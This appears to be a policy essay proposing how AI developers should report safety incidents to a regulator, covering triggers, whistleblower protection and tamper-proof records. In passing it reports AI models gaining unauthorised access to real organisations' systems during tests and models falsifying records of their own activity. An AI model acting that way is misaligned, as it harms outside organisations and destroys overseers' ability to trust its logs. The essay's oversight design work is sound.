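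Most people who notice a problem tell someone at work first. In a 2020 article in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch studied more than a million internal reports at US listed companies, using records from the largest provider of internal reporting systems. Companies whose employees used the systems more later faced fewer material lawsuits and government fines, and paid less in total. In a 2018 article about the research, they estimated that a company with noticeably heavier use than average had about 7% fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20% less in settlements over three years.

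Well-run companies may both encourage reports and get into less trouble, so the study doesn't prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. It also concerns ordinary misconduct and offers little evidence about rare catastrophes. But it is good evidence against treating a large number of reports as a sign of a bad company. A regulator that criticised developers for the number of concerns their staff raised would soon receive fewer of them.

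The law should protect people who report only internally as well as those who go to the regulator. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank financial reform law cover only people who have reported to the SEC. Someone fired after telling only a manager had to rely on weaker laws, and so was worse off for giving the company a chance to fix the problem first.

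### A channel that could work

Each developer would name a safety compliance officer, a deputy and a technical contact for every frontier model. The agency would name two officials for each developer, so that one could handle reports while the other was away. The compliance officer would have a legal duty to report and would not need a manager's permission. Whistleblowers would use a separate address at the agency, because the compliance officer may be involved in the wrongdoing.

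The duty to report should depend on events that people can observe, not on their judgement of how serious those events are. The following would trigger a report:

- A model does something outside the limits of its test, or might have done, and staff cannot explain it within 24 hours.
- A test result crosses one of the developer's own danger thresholds.
- Monitoring of a frontier model stops working for more than a few hours.
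- A manager overrules a written safety objection.
- The developer restricts an approved evaluator's access.
- The developer plans to dismiss, demote or move the officer, the deputy or a technical contact.

The officer would send a short message within 24 hours of a trigger and a fuller account within 72 hours. "We don't know yet" would be an acceptable answer in both. Within 14 days, the developer would have to explain the event or describe how it was still investigating. If people might be in immediate danger, the officer would phone at once.

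The agency would keep trade secrets confidential and would not tell the developer which employee had raised a concern. Rosenbacke and colleagues make a similar proposal, in which the supervisor knows who challenged a decision but the public summary omits the name. Managers can often guess who knew about a problem, so the law should also protect people from retaliation. If a developer dismissed a contact within two years of a report, it would have to prove to a judge that the report played no part, and keep paying the person until the judge ruled. An employee who had leaked secrets would still lose the job, and the developer could suspend that person's access immediately.

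The agency would also have to log when each report arrived, who read it, what they decided and why. If nobody made a decision within seven days, the report would go automatically to the agency's head and its inspector general. The agency would publish yearly statistics, including how long it took to respond and how many reports led a developer to change something. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions that changed after a challenge is more informative than the number of times someone stopped a model, because frequent stops may only mean that earlier checks were poor.

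### Would it have helped in May 2026?

OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised network traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July, according to a UN scientific panel cited by Rosenbacke and colleagues. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour reporting rule might not have helped, because OpenAI could have argued that it did not know it had a serious incident until July.

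Under the channel described above, if the engineers could not explain traffic from a test within a day, the officer would have had one more day to message the agency. An official there could then have asked whether the test was still running and whether the model could reach anyone else's systems. If OpenAI still had no answer after 14 days, the agency could have sent its own evaluators or asked the company to pause similar tests. All of this could have happened by the end of June, before the break-in in July.

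The agency could also have asked the other developers to check for similar incidents. After OpenAI disclosed the incident, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test records and found three cases, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. A report in May might have started that search roughly two months earlier.

It might also have failed. The engineers could have accepted a harmless explanation on the first day and never sent a report. The officials might have found the traffic no more alarming than the engineers did, as happened with the acid at Davis-Besse. A whistleblower channel would probably have done nothing in May, because nobody yet knew there was anything to report. A resident inspector could have noticed that staff kept mentioning the same oddity, but only by reading the right messages.

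A low threshold will produce many false alarms. Suppose five developers each see 200 oddities a month during tests and explain 95% of them within a day. The agency would receive 50 reports a month. At half a working day each, reading them would take 25 working days, slightly more than one person can do in a month. If developers had to report every oddity, the agency would receive 1,000 reports a month and need about 24 people to read them. The 24-hour rule keeps the workload manageable, but it also gives developers' staff a reason to accept the first plausible explanation. The agency should check a random sample of the explanations each month.

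### Scapegoats and missing records

Compliance officers may fear being blamed for decisions they couldn't control, and the fear has some basis. In 2014 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, the former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, for failing to stop fraud by some of its agents. He settled in 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban from similar work. The government argued that he had the authority to cut off the agents and had not used it. But if officers risked similar penalties for every honest mistake, good candidates would refuse the job, or accept it and report every trivial event to protect themselves.

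The law should punish an officer only for hiding information, lying or deliberately failing to report. The company would remain responsible for its models, as it is for personal data under the GDPR. The chief executive should have to reply in writing to the officer's written warnings, so that after an accident investigators could see whether the officer had failed to warn anyone or a manager had ignored the warning.

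A harder objection is that companies will stop writing things down. If any message about a strange test result might reach the regulator, lawyers may tell engineers to discuss such results only in person. That would hurt the company's own safety work, because engineers learn from one another's notes.

Banks had a similar problem. In December 2021 JPMorgan's securities business agreed to pay $200 million because employees, including managers, had discussed business on personal phones and messaging apps without keeping the records the law requires. Dozens of other firms later paid penalties for the same thing. The cases show that regulators can enforce a duty to keep records, but also that many people ignored it for years.

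Aviation offers a gentler approach. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to send confidential reports of safety problems to NASA, which does not regulate them. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, although crimes and accidents don't qualify. An AI law could likewise provide that a prompt and honest report would not by itself lead to a fine. The developer would still have to fix the problem, and the protection would not cover harm the developer had knowingly caused.

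A developer's computers also record much of what a model does during a test, even if no one writes about it. The law could require developers to keep these raw records for two years on a separate system that the model can't alter. The separation matters because OpenAI's models falsified records of their own activity, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Conversations between engineers are harder to capture, so the regulator has to rely on inspectors who can interview staff in private and on employees who believe they will keep their jobs if they answer honestly.
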